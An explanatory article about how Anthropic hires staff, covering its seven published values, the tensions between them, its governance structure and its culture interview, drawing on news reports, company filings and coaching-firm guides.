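# How Anthropic chooses its staff: published values, the culture interview and screening for commitment to the mission

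## What Anthropic is and how an application proceeds

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco. It develops Claude, a family of large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to write, answer questions and carry out tasks. The company says it hires for commitment to its mission as well as for skill. It publishes seven values that it expects staff to follow, holds a separate "culture interview" about candidates' own values, and limits how applicants may use AI.

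These practices matter more now that the company is large and rich. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, and the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million at the offer price, as Fore reported in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (2026). A job there now appeals to many people who have never thought about the dangers of AI.

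### Founding and legal form

Seven people founded Anthropic in January 2021. Most had worked at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and left over disagreements about AI safety. The founders include the siblings Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president. Dario Amodei wanted to build a more safety-conscious culture, according to a Washington Post article excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026). In a 2022 internal memo, he estimated a 20 to 30 percent chance that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) would destroy humanity or permanently stunt it.

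In a blog post that Fore quotes, Amodei gives three reasons for building a technology he considers dangerous: authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, and safe development is possible. He wrote that the company would stop if it ever came to think otherwise. Anthropic also hopes to push its rivals toward safer practice by competing with them. Critics can reject any of these claims, but the company is founded on them, and they explain why it wants recruits who take the danger seriously and are still willing to work on the technology.

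Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the US securities regulator before the share sale, Delaware law requires it to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. The charter commits the company to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity, and "the mission" refers to this commitment. The wording has changed once. The programmer Simon Willison found in Delaware incorporation papers that the 2021 version referred to humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement" and that every later document up to 2024 has the revised text (Willison, 2026).

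A duty to balance doesn't specify how much revenue Anthropic should give up for safety, and it is hard to see how it could. Anthropic has added some governance rules to this duty. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, generally elects a majority of the board. The founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. Employees other than the founders get shares that carry a vote on a few limited matters but no claim to money.

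### Why the company cares about motives

Most choices that affect safety never reach a board. An engineer who sees an odd test result the evening before a launch, for example, can report it and cause a delay, or decide that it is probably noise. A salesperson with a target to meet may hear a customer describe a slightly worrying use for Claude and have to decide whether to ask a follow-up question. No rulebook covers all such cases and managers see few of them, so a good deal depends on what the employee wants. Anthropic relies on the same idea in its company page, *Making AI systems you can rely on*, where it writes that staff make critical decisions every day and calls the mission the final arbiter of them.

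Employees can also object, or leave. Anthropic exists because a group of employees left another AI company. Staff who care about safety put some pressure on their managers, because managers who cut corners on safety risk losing people they cannot easily replace. Staff who came for the money would put pressure on them in the opposite direction. According to the Post, Amodei promised on the day of the listing to pace the training and release of AI systems for "as long as is necessary" to be confident of their safety. That promise is much easier to keep if staff are willing to accept delays.

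Hiring also matters for a formal reason. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from a close reading of the share-sale filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If Mowshowitz is right, whoever hires for Anthropic is also, in a small way, choosing who holds that power. Amodei treats hiring as important, and told Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan, that talent and culture take up 40 to 50 percent of Amodei's working time, according to Gazete Oksijen's *Anthropic CEO'su işe almayacağı 4 insan tipini sıraladı* (2026), a Turkish report of a Business Insider story.

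But staff act as a check only if they are willing to disagree with the company, and a company that selects for shared belief may end up with fewer people who are. One former employee, who left in 2026, described to the Post a pervasive attitude at Anthropic that since its people are the responsible ones, it is responsible for them to acquire more power. Someone who sincerely thinks that way could approve a risky decision with a clear conscience. So it matters whether the process selects people who worry about AI or people who trust Anthropic, and it helps to have separate terms for the qualities a company might look for.

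*Safety motivation* means wanting a job because one hopes to reduce the dangers of advanced AI, rather than for pay, status or interesting work. Most people have several motives at once, so safety motivation comes in degrees.

*Mission alignment* is the degree to which a candidate's own aims match the company's mission. It is broader than safety motivation. For example, a biologist who joins because AI might speed up the search for new drugs has a good deal of mission alignment but may have no safety motivation.

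*Mission screening* is any hiring step in which a company tries to admit people with mission alignment and turn others away. Such a screen could work well and still let in many people who rarely think about risk.

### The stages of an application

Anthropic's careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, has a section on how the company hires, but it doesn't list the stages or mention a culture interview, reference checks or the number of rounds. The closest thing to an official sequence is in Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025), a guidance page for applicants. It covers the résumé and application questions, then take-home assessments (work samples that candidates complete alone), then live interviews.

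The rest of the information comes from outside Anthropic. The fullest news account is Jo Constantz's feature in Bloomberg Businessweek, published on 28 May 2026. Candidates go through up to five rounds of interviews and tests, according to The Decoder's summary of the feature in *Anthropic bans AI tools during job interviews*. Candidates' accounts and coaching firms' guides add detail, mostly about software engineers. Together, these sources give roughly the following order.

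**The written form.** Fortune (2025) reported that in May 2025 every job posting opened with a box where applicants had to answer yes or no to the company's policy on using AI in applications. An open question followed, "Why Anthropic?", with space for 200 to 400 words. The company first asks about motive here, and this is the stage where an answer is easiest to fake. Some people probably bypass this form, since Anthropic also looks for candidates itself and uses Claude to help find them.

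**The recruiter call.** An anonymous software engineer's application began with a call from a recruiter, according to *Software Engineer Interview* (2025), a review on Glassdoor, where workers rate employers. Leon Staff, a firm that coaches engineers for interviews at AI companies, says the call lasts 30 minutes. Constantz, a reporter, said in a television interview with Bloomberg that, according to recruiters, even very senior engineers and executives now answer when Anthropic calls.

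**The skill test** for engineers has usually been an online coding session, which Leon Staff puts at 90 minutes. Anthropic confirms on its careers page that it uses the coding tools Colab and CodeSignal for technical roles and lets candidates look things up. Some roles add a take-home assessment. *What Is the Anthropic Interview Process Like?*, another preparation guide, by Design Gurus, describes it as more a realistic task than a puzzle. Practice differs between teams and is changing quickly. Cawley's *Anthropic hiring manager says he stopped giving coding interviews* (October 2026) reported that one manager had dropped the coding interview because Claude is better at it than the candidates.

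**The main interviews.** The Glassdoor reviewer had four interviews in one block, by video. Design Gurus says candidates usually have four to six, often in two blocks on separate days, and reach the second block only if the first goes well. They usually include one or two coding interviews, a conversation about values and a talk with the hiring manager, plus a system design interview for senior engineers. Anthropic describes the interviews for non-technical roles as conversational.

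These counts differ from each other and from Constantz's figure of five. Design Gurus lists six rounds, but its fifth "round" is the whole block of interviews. The most likely explanation is that people count rounds differently, and that the process varies by role and has changed over time.

Every candidate has a culture interview with an employee the company has nominated to conduct it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relied on people familiar with the process. The interview covers the candidate's values, worldview and handling of moral dilemmas. Its place in the order is uncertain, though Design Gurus puts a values conversation among the main interviews. A candidate who fails the culture interview has almost no chance of getting the job, according to The Decoder's summary of the Bloomberg feature.

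Daniela Amodei has said that the company has held the interview "since day one". The Post found support for this in an archived copy of the careers page from 2022 and in the accounts of former employees, who said that even back-office recruits had to do it. The current careers page mentions that interviewers will ask what motivates candidates or draws them to the work, but not that there is a separate interview on the subject.

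**References and offer.** Both coaching guides place references late in the process, next to "team matching", when the company decides which group a successful candidate will join. The Glassdoor reviewer was asked for references after passing the main interviews, heard nothing for two weeks after sending them, wrote to the hiring manager, and eventually got no offer. According to Axios, offers are fixed and candidates do not negotiate. Anthropic lets people take their time to decide and finish their interviews elsewhere. Amodei asks those who accept because of a responsible practice at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down that this was why.

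Anthropic states in its 2025 guidance that it uses Claude to develop interview questions, transcribe interviews and analyse hiring figures, but does not let Claude make hiring decisions.

### The rules on the careers page

Anthropic sets no general requirement for a degree or for experience in machine learning, the branch of computing behind models like Claude. About half of its technical staff had no such experience before they joined. About half have PhDs, while "plenty of brilliant colleagues never went to college". The two groups can overlap, since a physicist with a doctorate may never have trained a model. The company suggests that applicants put independent research, a thoughtful blog post or a contribution to open-source software at the top of the résumé. It also advises people with an engineering background to apply as engineers even if research attracts them, because they will do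 better in the interviews and have as much influence after they join.

For non-technical roles, Anthropic looks for clarity, judgment and "a genuine interest in the mission". The page has no equivalent phrase for engineers and researchers, although the company will ask them about motivation too. Reports on the culture interview by Axios and The Decoder indicate that engineers do not face easier screening.

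Rejected candidates may apply again after 12 months, or sooner if their experience or skills have materially changed. Like many large employers, Anthropic gives no feedback on résumés or interviews. Rejected candidates therefore usually cannot tell whether their code, their references or their answers about values were to blame, which makes the process harder to understand.

### What the public record consists of

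Public evidence about how Anthropic hires is thin. The company's own pages are the best source for its formal rules, but a poor one for whether the screening works. The careers page doesn't give pass rates or explain how interviewers score a culture interview. Anthropic also has reasons to present its staff as committed to safety, since this helps it with recruits, customers and regulators. Its legal filings are more careful and can be blunt. In them, the company warns investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (2026). But that warning isn't evidence of why employees joined.

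There are only a handful of news reports. Constantz spoke to candidates and recruiters, the Post to more than a dozen people familiar with the company's ethos, and Axios to a few people who would not give their names. These are the most useful outside accounts, especially where they agree, as they do that the culture interview exists and is important. But they can't show what a typical candidate goes through, because people who talk to reporters are not a random sample.

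Anonymous posts have that problem to a greater degree. Nobody can check that the writer ever interviewed at Anthropic, and people with a grievance or a success to report are more likely to post. Their impressions also differ. The reviewer who waited on references rated the experience negative, while another candidate on Glassdoor found the process demanding but thoughtful and said the interviewers seemed to care a great deal about whether applicants understood the mission.

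Applicants who pay for private coaching spend $4,600 on average, according to Bloomberg, and some of the coaches are current employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who work anonymously. A coaching firm's guide may therefore contain inside knowledge, but the firm also earns more if readers find the process frightening and full of hidden traps. The details are not always right either. Leon Staff calls the last of its six stages "Offer and Negotiation", although there is nothing to negotiate if Axios is correct.

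## The seven published values and what they ask of staff

Anthropic lists seven values on its company and careers pages, with a short paragraph under each: act for the global good; hold light and shade; be good to our users; ignite a race to the top on safety; do the simple thing that works; be helpful, honest, and harmless; and put the mission first. Anthropic says they guide how staff work together and make decisions.

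It is unclear when Anthropic wrote this list. The company already had values on its website in early 2024, according to Bain Capital Ventures' *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei on How To Maintain Your Startup’s Culture in Hypergrowth* (2024), a page based on a short talk by Anthropic's president. The wording has not changed since at least mid-2025, as the current text matches Anthropic's company page from June of that year and its July careers page, *Join the team*.

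In the talk, Daniela Amodei says a company value should leave people able to name something they will do differently because of it. She also wants interviewers to settle which qualities they are assessing and how, since otherwise they tend to pick people who remind them of themselves. So a good value changes what staff do, and an interviewer can tell who already acts that way. Anthropic's seven values vary a good deal on both counts.

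Four of the seven values are mainly about purpose, two are about conduct towards other people, and one is about working method. Only "ignite a race to the top on safety" is chiefly about safety. Anthropic also writes of "safely guiding the world" under "act for the global good", of risks to humanity under "hold light and shade", and of avoiding harm under "be helpful, honest, and harmless". The other three paragraphs don't mention the dangers of AI, and the one under "put the mission first" doesn't define the mission.

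### Purpose

Under "act for the global good", Anthropic asks staff to aim for the best long-run outcome for humanity and to be "very bold" in making AI a force for good. Staff who take this seriously can't pick a project because it suits their own team at everyone else's expense. But the value gives little help with everyday decisions. An engineer can't work out which of two databases is better for humanity, and "bold" could describe launching a model early or refusing to launch it. The value is also hard to test for, because almost no applicant will admit to not caring about humanity. An interviewer can get better evidence by asking about a time when the candidate gave something up for strangers, but many able young candidates have not yet had much to give up.

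"Hold light and shade" is more a belief than a behaviour. Anthropic believes that AI could bring unprecedented risks and benefits, and that people need to keep both in mind. This would exclude candidates who think the risks are science fiction and those who see nothing to gain from the technology. An interviewer can test it fairly well by asking candidates to argue the side that comes less naturally to them, though this mostly tests knowledge and fair-mindedness. Someone who has read a few essays could do it without caring about either side.

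People who share this belief can also disagree about whether to build AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei concludes from it that Anthropic should take a middle way between not building the technology and building it too fast. Someone else could agree with everything under "hold light and shade" and conclude that nobody should build the technology yet. For the belief to be a reason to work at Anthropic, a candidate must also think that a careful company at the front of the field makes the whole industry safer.

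"Ignite a race to the top on safety" contains that premise. The idea is that AI developers should have to compete on safety, as carmakers compete on crash tests. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes several ways one company could bring this about. It can publish safety techniques that others adopt, attract the best staff with responsible practices so that rivals have to match those practices, and publish detailed risk analyses that help the public oversee the industry. Amodei adds that the phrase does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

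For staff, this value makes safety a "collective responsibility", so a product engineer can't leave it all to a safety team. It would also seem to rule out keeping a good safety technique secret for commercial advantage, since rivals couldn't then copy it. An interviewer can test whether a candidate understands the strategy and can criticise it, but not much else, because the strategy belongs to the company and few employees carry it out personally.

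Anthropic supports the strategy with the factual claim that safe systems are everyone's job, "and the market agrees". This is only partly true by Amodei's own account, since he accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom. The market also includes customers who want fewer refusals, and Amodei has said that rivals sometimes use the strictness of Anthropic's biological safeguards to sell their own products.

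"Put the mission first" is the most demanding of the four. Anthropic calls the mission the "final arbiter" of decisions and tells staff that none of them are bystanders. That rules out defending a budget, a promotion or the value of one's shares when doing so conflicts with the mission, and keeping quiet about a problem because it belongs to another department. This is easy to promise in an interview, so interviewers have tried to make applicants think about what they could lose by keeping the promise. One applicant told Axios about having to imagine a safety decision that made the company's stock worthless.

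### Conduct and working method

Anthropic defines "users" broadly in its value "Be good to our users". The term covers its customers, policy-makers, its own employees (whom it calls "Ants") and anyone its technology or actions affect. A translator who has never opened Claude but has lost work to it is a user in this sense. Anthropic expects staff to treat all these people with generosity and kindness, and to go "above and beyond" for them. The value would exclude someone who misleads a customer to close a sale, and presumably someone who misleads a legislator. It gives no guidance on whom staff should favour when they can't please everyone.

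Anthropic asks its staff to be "helpful, honest, and harmless", the same phrase it uses to describe what it wants Claude to be. Its explanation of this value for staff is mostly about getting along. Anthropic calls itself a "high-trust, low-ego organization" (low ego is also a hiring criterion) where people speak kindly and directly, assume good intentions in a disagreement, repair relationships and do urgent work whatever their job title. The explanation includes little about honesty beyond the word "directly".

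This value does well on Daniela Amodei's test, because someone who snapped at a colleague in the morning knows from it what to do that afternoon. An interviewer can ask about a candidate's last serious disagreement at work, though the company would learn more from a junior colleague's reference than from the candidate's own account.

"Do the simple thing that works" is the only value about method. Staff should care about the size of their impact, not the sophistication of their methods, and should start with the simplest solution and improve it from there. Building an elaborate model because it would look good in a publication would go against this value. Anthropic adds that the value does not excuse haphazard work. A work sample can test for it by giving candidates a problem with both a plain and a fancy solution and seeing which they try first.

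The easiest values to test are therefore the least specific to Anthropic. Plenty of software firms want kind people who avoid needless complexity. Anthropic stands out for its account of what AI may do to the world, and on that subject an interviewer mostly has to rely on what candidates say about themselves. A candidate could also satisfy much of the list without being motivated by safety. For example, a biologist who joins to speed up drug discovery acts for the global good, is good to users, works simply and puts the mission first as he or she understands it.

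### Where the values conflict

Any list of seven values will produce conflicts, which is a problem mainly if staff can't tell what to do when one arises.

Anthropic's own strategy is the largest example of conflict between boldness and the avoidance of harm. Amodei concedes in his November essay that the race to the top works better for the leading company, which has more influence over the others, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. If faster progress is dangerous, as he now argues, then boldly staying ahead does some of the harm that staff are supposed to avoid.

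How far the gain justifies the harm depends partly on whether Anthropic needs to lead. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei said in October 2026 that the strategy only works for a company at the frontier. In a footnote to the November essay, he writes that it still works to some extent for a company that is not in front, but less powerfully. These statements are compatible, since several companies can be at the frontier at once, but the footnote weakens the case for being first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic induces others to race towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) as well as towards better practice, and that the practice at the "top" of this race is still "woefully inadequate". The seven values do not settle whether the gain is worth the harm. Someone who agrees with Mowshowitz will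 think it is not, but someone who thinks careful engineering can solve the problem may well accept the trade.

Serving customers can also conflict with delaying a release. Anthropic first had its Mythos-class models, which have strong hacking abilities, in February 2026. It did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their misuse for cyberattacks. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. Constantin reported that Amodei told critics the company had probably lost a large part of a lead of several months by waiting.

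Employees could have cited "be good to our users" either to support releasing the model in March, because paying customers wanted it, or to support waiting, because hackers might use it to attack a hospital, which is also a user. The broad definition does stop staff from disregarding people outside the company, but it doesn't settle whose interests should come first when users' interests conflict. The same conflict arises on a smaller scale with the biological safeguards, which Amodei says are strict enough that biologists joke about them. Those biologists are users with a fair complaint, but the people the safeguards protect from biological weapons are users too.

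The mission doesn't automatically favour waiting in such cases. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the character the company wants Claude to have, calls commercial success "central to our mission", because revenue pays for research on the most advanced models and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms. A sales manager can therefore sincerely argue for an early release in the name of the mission.

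Anthropic has accepted a real cost to delay at least once, with Mythos. Amodei included that decision in a list of nine costly ones when he replied to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had criticised the company over a leaked AI safety bill. As a chief executive defending his company, Amodei would naturally leave out any occasions when it put revenue first. Mowshowitz, who covered the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), credits the company with bold stands at substantial cost and finds other decisions deeply disappointing. His mixed view seems about right given the public evidence, which suggests that Anthropic sometimes gives up money for its values but that outsiders cannot predict when it will.

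The conflict between kindness and blunt dissent is a problem for individual employees more than for the company. In her talk, Daniela Amodei warns that "one person's kind is another person's direct" and that companies need to illustrate such values with examples. Anthropic's published text gives none. It asks people to communicate "kindly and directly" and to assume good intentions, which is fine when the dispute is over a deadline. But a researcher who suspects a manager of playing down a worrying test result has to consider that the manager's intentions may not be good in order to raise it. A researcher who tries hard to be kind may also soften the message until nobody acts on it.

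On the other hand, people who trust each other can often say harsher things with less damage, and staff who expect a fair hearing are more likely to speak up. Bain Capital Ventures says the company wants its team aligned while leaving room for disagreement. Whether kindness encourages or suppresses dissent probably depends on how managers treat the first few people who object. One senior employee's experience is not encouraging. Meyer's *Mission as Management* quotes Anthropic's head of safeguards research saying, on resigning, how hard it is to let values govern actions.

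### Whether "put the mission first" settles disputes

Anthropic writes that the mission lets people act swiftly together instead of "being pulled in multiple directions by competing goals". This works when one of the competing goals is selfish. If a team leader wants to keep a failing project alive to get promoted, everyone, including the leader, can see that putting the mission first means ending the project.

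It does not work when two people both put the mission first but disagree about what the mission requires. An example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will assess and reduce catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic published the first version in September 2023. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the main change in version 3 is that the company no longer commits to withholding a potentially unsafe model if another developer has already released one.

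One employee might think that the mission required keeping the old commitment, because a promise that can be dropped under competitive pressure gives no protection when that pressure is strong. Another might reply that if Anthropic stops alone, less careful companies take the lead and the world is no safer. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, takes both worries seriously. On balance it prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't follow in practice, but it leaves open whether the change will do good overall. Both employees are putting the mission first, but they disagree about how other companies will behave, which no statement of values could settle.

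Anthropic did not have to change its values when it changed the policy. The values are compatible with both versions, which is a good indication that they do little to constrain a decision of that size.

In practice, the leadership decides what the mission requires for large decisions, within the limits that the board and the Trust set. For small ones, the staff involved decide, and Amodei influences them indirectly by spending a large share of his time on culture. According to Fortune, he can no longer weigh in on every technical and product decision, so he concentrates on keeping the mission and values clear and everyone working towards the same mission.

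This matters for hiring because an interviewer could read "put the mission first" in two ways. It could mean that the company wants people who would give up money or status for the mission, whatever they think the mission requires, or that it wants people who share the leadership's current view of what the mission requires. An interviewer who took the first reading would accept a candidate who thinks version 3 of the scaling policy was a mistake and would say so at work. An interviewer who took the second might reject that candidate, and Anthropic would lose one of the people best placed to notice later mistakes.

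### Telling rivals why they lost

Amodei uses the values in recruitment in one way that doesn't depend on judging anyone's character. He asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. He described this request in the essay he released on 30 November 2026, but he had already spoken about it at the Cerebral Valley AI Summit in San Francisco on 20 November 2024, which Fortune (2024) covered.

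In the more elaborate 2024 version, new hires were to write a document for the company they had rejected, listing their reasons. Amodei said, in remarks that Fore quotes, that after five such documents the other company "gets really sick of it" and soon has a team doing the same thing.

When Anthropic adopts a practice, such as having a team that tests models for dangerous abilities, some candidates with several offers may choose Anthropic because of it. The companies they turn down would normally put this down to pay or prestige, since people who decline a job tend to be vague about why. The request gives those companies better information. Once a rival has heard the same reason from several people it wanted to hire, it can weigh copying the practice against losing more of them. If copying is the better option, even a company with no interest in safety has a reason to do it. Amodei compares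 the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because it is decentralised and often implicit.

The argument is good, but it relies on candidates giving their true reasons. Mowshowitz likes the practice overall but worries about this assumption. Anthropic requires cultural fit, so a candidate who wants the job has a motive to cite a safety practice whether or not it matters to them. The rival then hears that the practice is important to recruits when the real attraction was the work or the shares. Amodei makes his request only after a candidate has accepted, which helps a little because the person already has the job. But someone who gave a noble reason in the interviews is unlikely to give the chief executive a different one a week later.

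Mowshowitz thinks the effects are usually good even so. Better safety testing is still an improvement, even if a rival adopts it because of a mistaken belief about recruits. But the rival may drop the practice if it later discovers that recruits mostly go where the pay is best. It could also do something easier and copy only what candidates can see from outside, since a three-person team with the right name might be enough to stop the complaints.

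Amodei writes that "almost without fail", once a few candidates have spoken up, other companies become much more interested in the practice. This is a weaker claim than the one he made in 2024, when he said that rivals ended up with a team of their own. He names neither the companies nor the practices. He has seen more of these cases than anyone outside the company, but he also has a stake in the claim being true, since Anthropic justifies its existence partly by its effect on other companies.

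The best documented case of imitation is the scaling policy. GovAI records that Anthropic was the first company to publish such a safety framework and that 11 others have since adopted similar ones. These then served as a foundation for regulation, including in California. This is good evidence that a practice can spread from Anthropic to the rest of the industry, but much weaker evidence about job candidates. Companies may have copied the framework to satisfy governments or customers, or because their own safety staff asked for it.

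Another claim that rivals copied Anthropic looks doubtful. *Anthropic leadership conversation*, a post on the forum LessWrong with notes on a recorded discussion among the founders, quotes the co-founder Jack Clark as saying that other labs "almost immediately" cloned Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities. A commenter who had helped to start early tests of this kind recalled that they began in the summer of 2022 at all three leading companies, credited the idea mainly to Beth Barnes and Jade Leung, and knew of no close copy of the red team outside Anthropic. These are memories in a comment thread, the commenter allowed that the idea might have come from Anthropic, and others corrected some of the dates. Still, they show how easily a company can think its rivals copied an idea that others already had.

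Imitation can also lower standards. GovAI hopes other developers will adopt the risk reports that came with version 3 of the scaling policy, but worries that some will use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. A candidate's letter could help counter that only if Anthropic still followed the stricter practice.

The evidence for the hiring mechanism would be better if a recruiter or executive at a rival company confirmed that losing candidates had led it to change a policy. Failing that, one could check whether practices spread first to the companies that compete with Anthropic for the same people, and only later to developers that rarely do. If both groups adopted them equally fast, the letters from new hires would probably not be the cause.

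## The culture interview and what counts as mission alignment

The seven values do not specify whether Anthropic wants people who would make sacrifices for the mission or people who agree with its leaders about how to pursue it. In practice, much depends on the culture interview, in which an employee asks the candidate about values, moral choices and the risks of AI but does not assess technical skill.

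According to Bain Capital Ventures, Daniela Amodei introduced the culture interview, having led recruiting at OpenAI and the payments company Stripe. In her talk for the firm, she says Anthropic has held one "since day one" so that candidates learn what kind of company they are joining and Anthropic learns how they will work with others.

Her more recent description is more about motive. In Sixth Street's *A Conversation with Daniela Amodei, Co-Founder and President of Anthropic*, a podcast from January 2026, she names three qualities that interviewers look for. She says mission alignment means being at Anthropic because one cares about "the public benefit mission". Integrity means having made difficult decisions to stand up for one's values, "whatever those are". Collaboration means working well with other people. She says interviewers look for other qualities too, but declines to name them.

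The interview questions have also changed over the years. Two former employees told Axios that a question setting the mission against the share price had not always been part of the interview. So although the interview has a long history, Anthropic may not always have used it to screen for the same thing.

### Format and scoring

Candidates for every role and level of seniority have to take the culture interview if they get that far. *I failed my Anthropic interview* (Fail. Learn. Repeat., 2025) is a blogger's detailed account of applying for a research fellowship. The culture interview was the last of three parts of the final stage, after a research brainstorm and a five-hour take-home assignment. The blogger got stuck in the brainstorm, and the recruiter cancelled the rest the next day. For that role at least, Anthropic tested candidates' values only after they had shown they could do the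 work.

The company nominates the employees who conduct the interview but has not made public how it chooses them. They can come from any department, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic面试禁止使用AI，独特文化面试考察价值观* (2026), a Chinese commentary that retells much of the Bloomberg Businessweek feature, so someone from marketing may score an engineer. One clear advantage is that a marketer doesn't need the vacancy filled, whereas a hiring manager who has been short of engineers for six months has a strong reason to overlook a doubt about motive. But a marketer may struggle to tell whether a researcher's unusual view of AI risk is well thought out or merely strange.

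The interview lasts 45 minutes, according to Pelaez's *Anthropic Culture Interview (questions and prep)*, a guide from a firm that sells mock interviews. The fellowship applicant's schedule allowed an hour. A former employee told Axios that Anthropic gives its interviewers suggested questions but not a full script, so two people applying for the same job may have quite different conversations.

Accounts of the interview agree most closely on the follow-up questions. The *Anthropic Culture Guide* from Exponent, another coaching firm, describes interviewers probing a single answer for several minutes. Kevin Landucci, a California career coach quoted by Huxiu, says interviewers usually follow up on a moral dilemma by asking what the candidate was thinking, what they did, and how they judge it now. One researcher who took the interview in 2025 described rapid questions from an interviewer who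 interrupted whenever an answer stopped yielding new information.

A low score in the culture interview can end an otherwise strong application. Huxiu describes the interviewer as having a veto, even over a candidate who has passed every technical interview. The Decoder says, slightly more softly, that failing all but ends a candidate's chances, and Exponent reports that recruiters warn applicants about it. Whether the interviewer has a true veto matters in borderline cases, because a veto would let Anthropic reject a good engineer on one employee's reading of one conversation, without a second person looking at the evidence. There is no public information on the scoring scale, the pass mark or any right of review.

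### The reported questions

Candidates have to describe a moral quandary they have faced and how they handled it, according to Axios. Exponent's versions of the question are about candidates' moral conflicts with their work, and whether they would do the work anyway.

If a candidate once found that an employer was selling customers' location data, the interviewer can learn whether the candidate noticed the problem unprompted, whom they told, what they lost as a result, and how honest they are about their own part in it. Someone who went along with the sale for a year and regrets it may give a more useful answer than someone who describes acting bravely throughout. Pelaez warns that seeming too perfect counts against a candidate. Landucci advises choosing a dilemma that would make anyone hesitate but would not have destroyed the company, such as a disputed decision about user data, and showing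 real discomfort.

This question favours people who have faced a dilemma at work that makes a good answer. A 24-year-old who has written software for two years at a decent company may not have faced one, and a lawyer or doctor may have faced many but be bound to keep them confidential.

According to Huxiu, Daniela Amodei said on a podcast that her favourite question is what unusual beliefs a candidate holds, and when they have stuck to one in an uncomfortable situation. Huxiu's interpretation is that she cares less about the belief than about whether the person can hold a position under challenge and explain why.

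This is relevant to the job, since an engineer who wants to delay a launch may have to hold an unpopular view among tired colleagues. But stubborn people also hold unpopular views under pressure. Exponent lists a question that would help to distinguish courage from stubbornness, about a time when the candidate disagreed with someone and later realised the other person was right. An interviewer who asks both questions can look for someone who gives way to arguments but not to discomfort. The belief also has to have been unpopular with the people around the candidate. Worrying about AI probably takes less courage at a San Francisco dinner party than in the sales department of a company that makes AI products.

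Interviewers may ask candidates what concerns they have about Anthropic's approach or direction. Several sources support this. Constantz told Bloomberg television that Anthropic wants people who think differently or push back, but that it also has "a very defined sense of their own culture". Landucci told candidates that a well-reasoned challenge to how the company pursues its mission earns a lot of credit.

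A good answer shows that the candidate has studied the company and can separate its purpose from its conduct. It also takes some nerve, since few people enjoy criticising an employer they hope to join. But applicants now know that criticism scores well. Pelaez tells them to avoid agreeing with everything and to show "a healthy level of skepticism". Once every prepared candidate arrives with a criticism, the interviewer has to judge what kind it is. Saying that Anthropic should publish more of its safety research is safe and close to a compliment. The interviewer learns more from a candidate who takes the risk of saying that the company should not have dropped a safety commitment.

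The guides list many other questions, but some seem to come from other interviews. Pelaez sorted questions that candidates for various roles had reported on Glassdoor, and the list includes requests to present past research and to name the performance figures used for a product. More plausible examples for the culture interview are what a candidate would never compromise on, whom they admire despite disagreeing with that person's values, and what they would do if an AI began to feel sad.

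### What mission alignment can be confused with

Mission alignment is the extent to which a person's hopes for the world match the company's purpose. Interviewers can easily mistake other qualities for it, partly because these qualities often occur together.

Loyalty to the company can be mistaken for mission alignment. A loyal employee wants Anthropic to succeed and stands by it, while a mission-aligned employee wants AI to turn out well and wants Anthropic to succeed only as far as that helps. The two are hard to tell apart until the company makes a decision that harms its mission. Then the loyal employee defends the decision, and the mission-aligned employee objects or leaves, as Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. Asking candidates to criticize Anthropic is a fair test, at least for catching people who admire the company too much to find fault with it.

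Dario Amodei has a reason to value something close to loyalty. He says in Business Chief's *Dario Amodei* that Anthropic tries to hire people it trusts, because he can then be "entirely unfiltered" with them. That requires staff who keep confidences, which people can do even if they disagree with nearly everything they are told. But an interviewer worried about leaks might trust a frank critic less than a quiet admirer, and would probably misjudge some candidates as a result.

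Agreement with Anthropic's strategy is harder to separate from mission alignment. A candidate can share the mission's goal and still think that competing at the front of the field is a bad way to achieve it. Whether a candidate who says so passes depends on the interviewer. The Washington Post article that Slashdot excerpted reports that Dario Amodei's essays, memos and twice-monthly talks have established a "constellation of beliefs" at the company. An interviewer who has absorbed those beliefs may, without intending to select for agreement, rate candidates who share them as thoughtful and those who don't as confused.

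Belief in catastrophic AI risk is a forecast, and people with any motive can hold it. An investor may think AI could kill everyone and still buy the shares. Mission alignment doesn't require the belief either, since the biologist who joins to help develop new drugs may think a catastrophe very unlikely. Some of the questions on Pelaez's list, such as what could happen if nobody monitored AI, test whether the candidate holds this belief and how much they have read about it.

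Mission alignment is also different from membership of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find the most effective ways of doing good. Many of them worry about AI, but some think Anthropic makes the world more dangerous, and plenty of people share Anthropic's aims without having heard of the movement. None of the reported questions is about membership. Members probably still have an advantage over an equally committed outsider, such as a nurse who retrained as an engineer, because they have spent years discussing AI risk with friends and can do it fluently under pressure.

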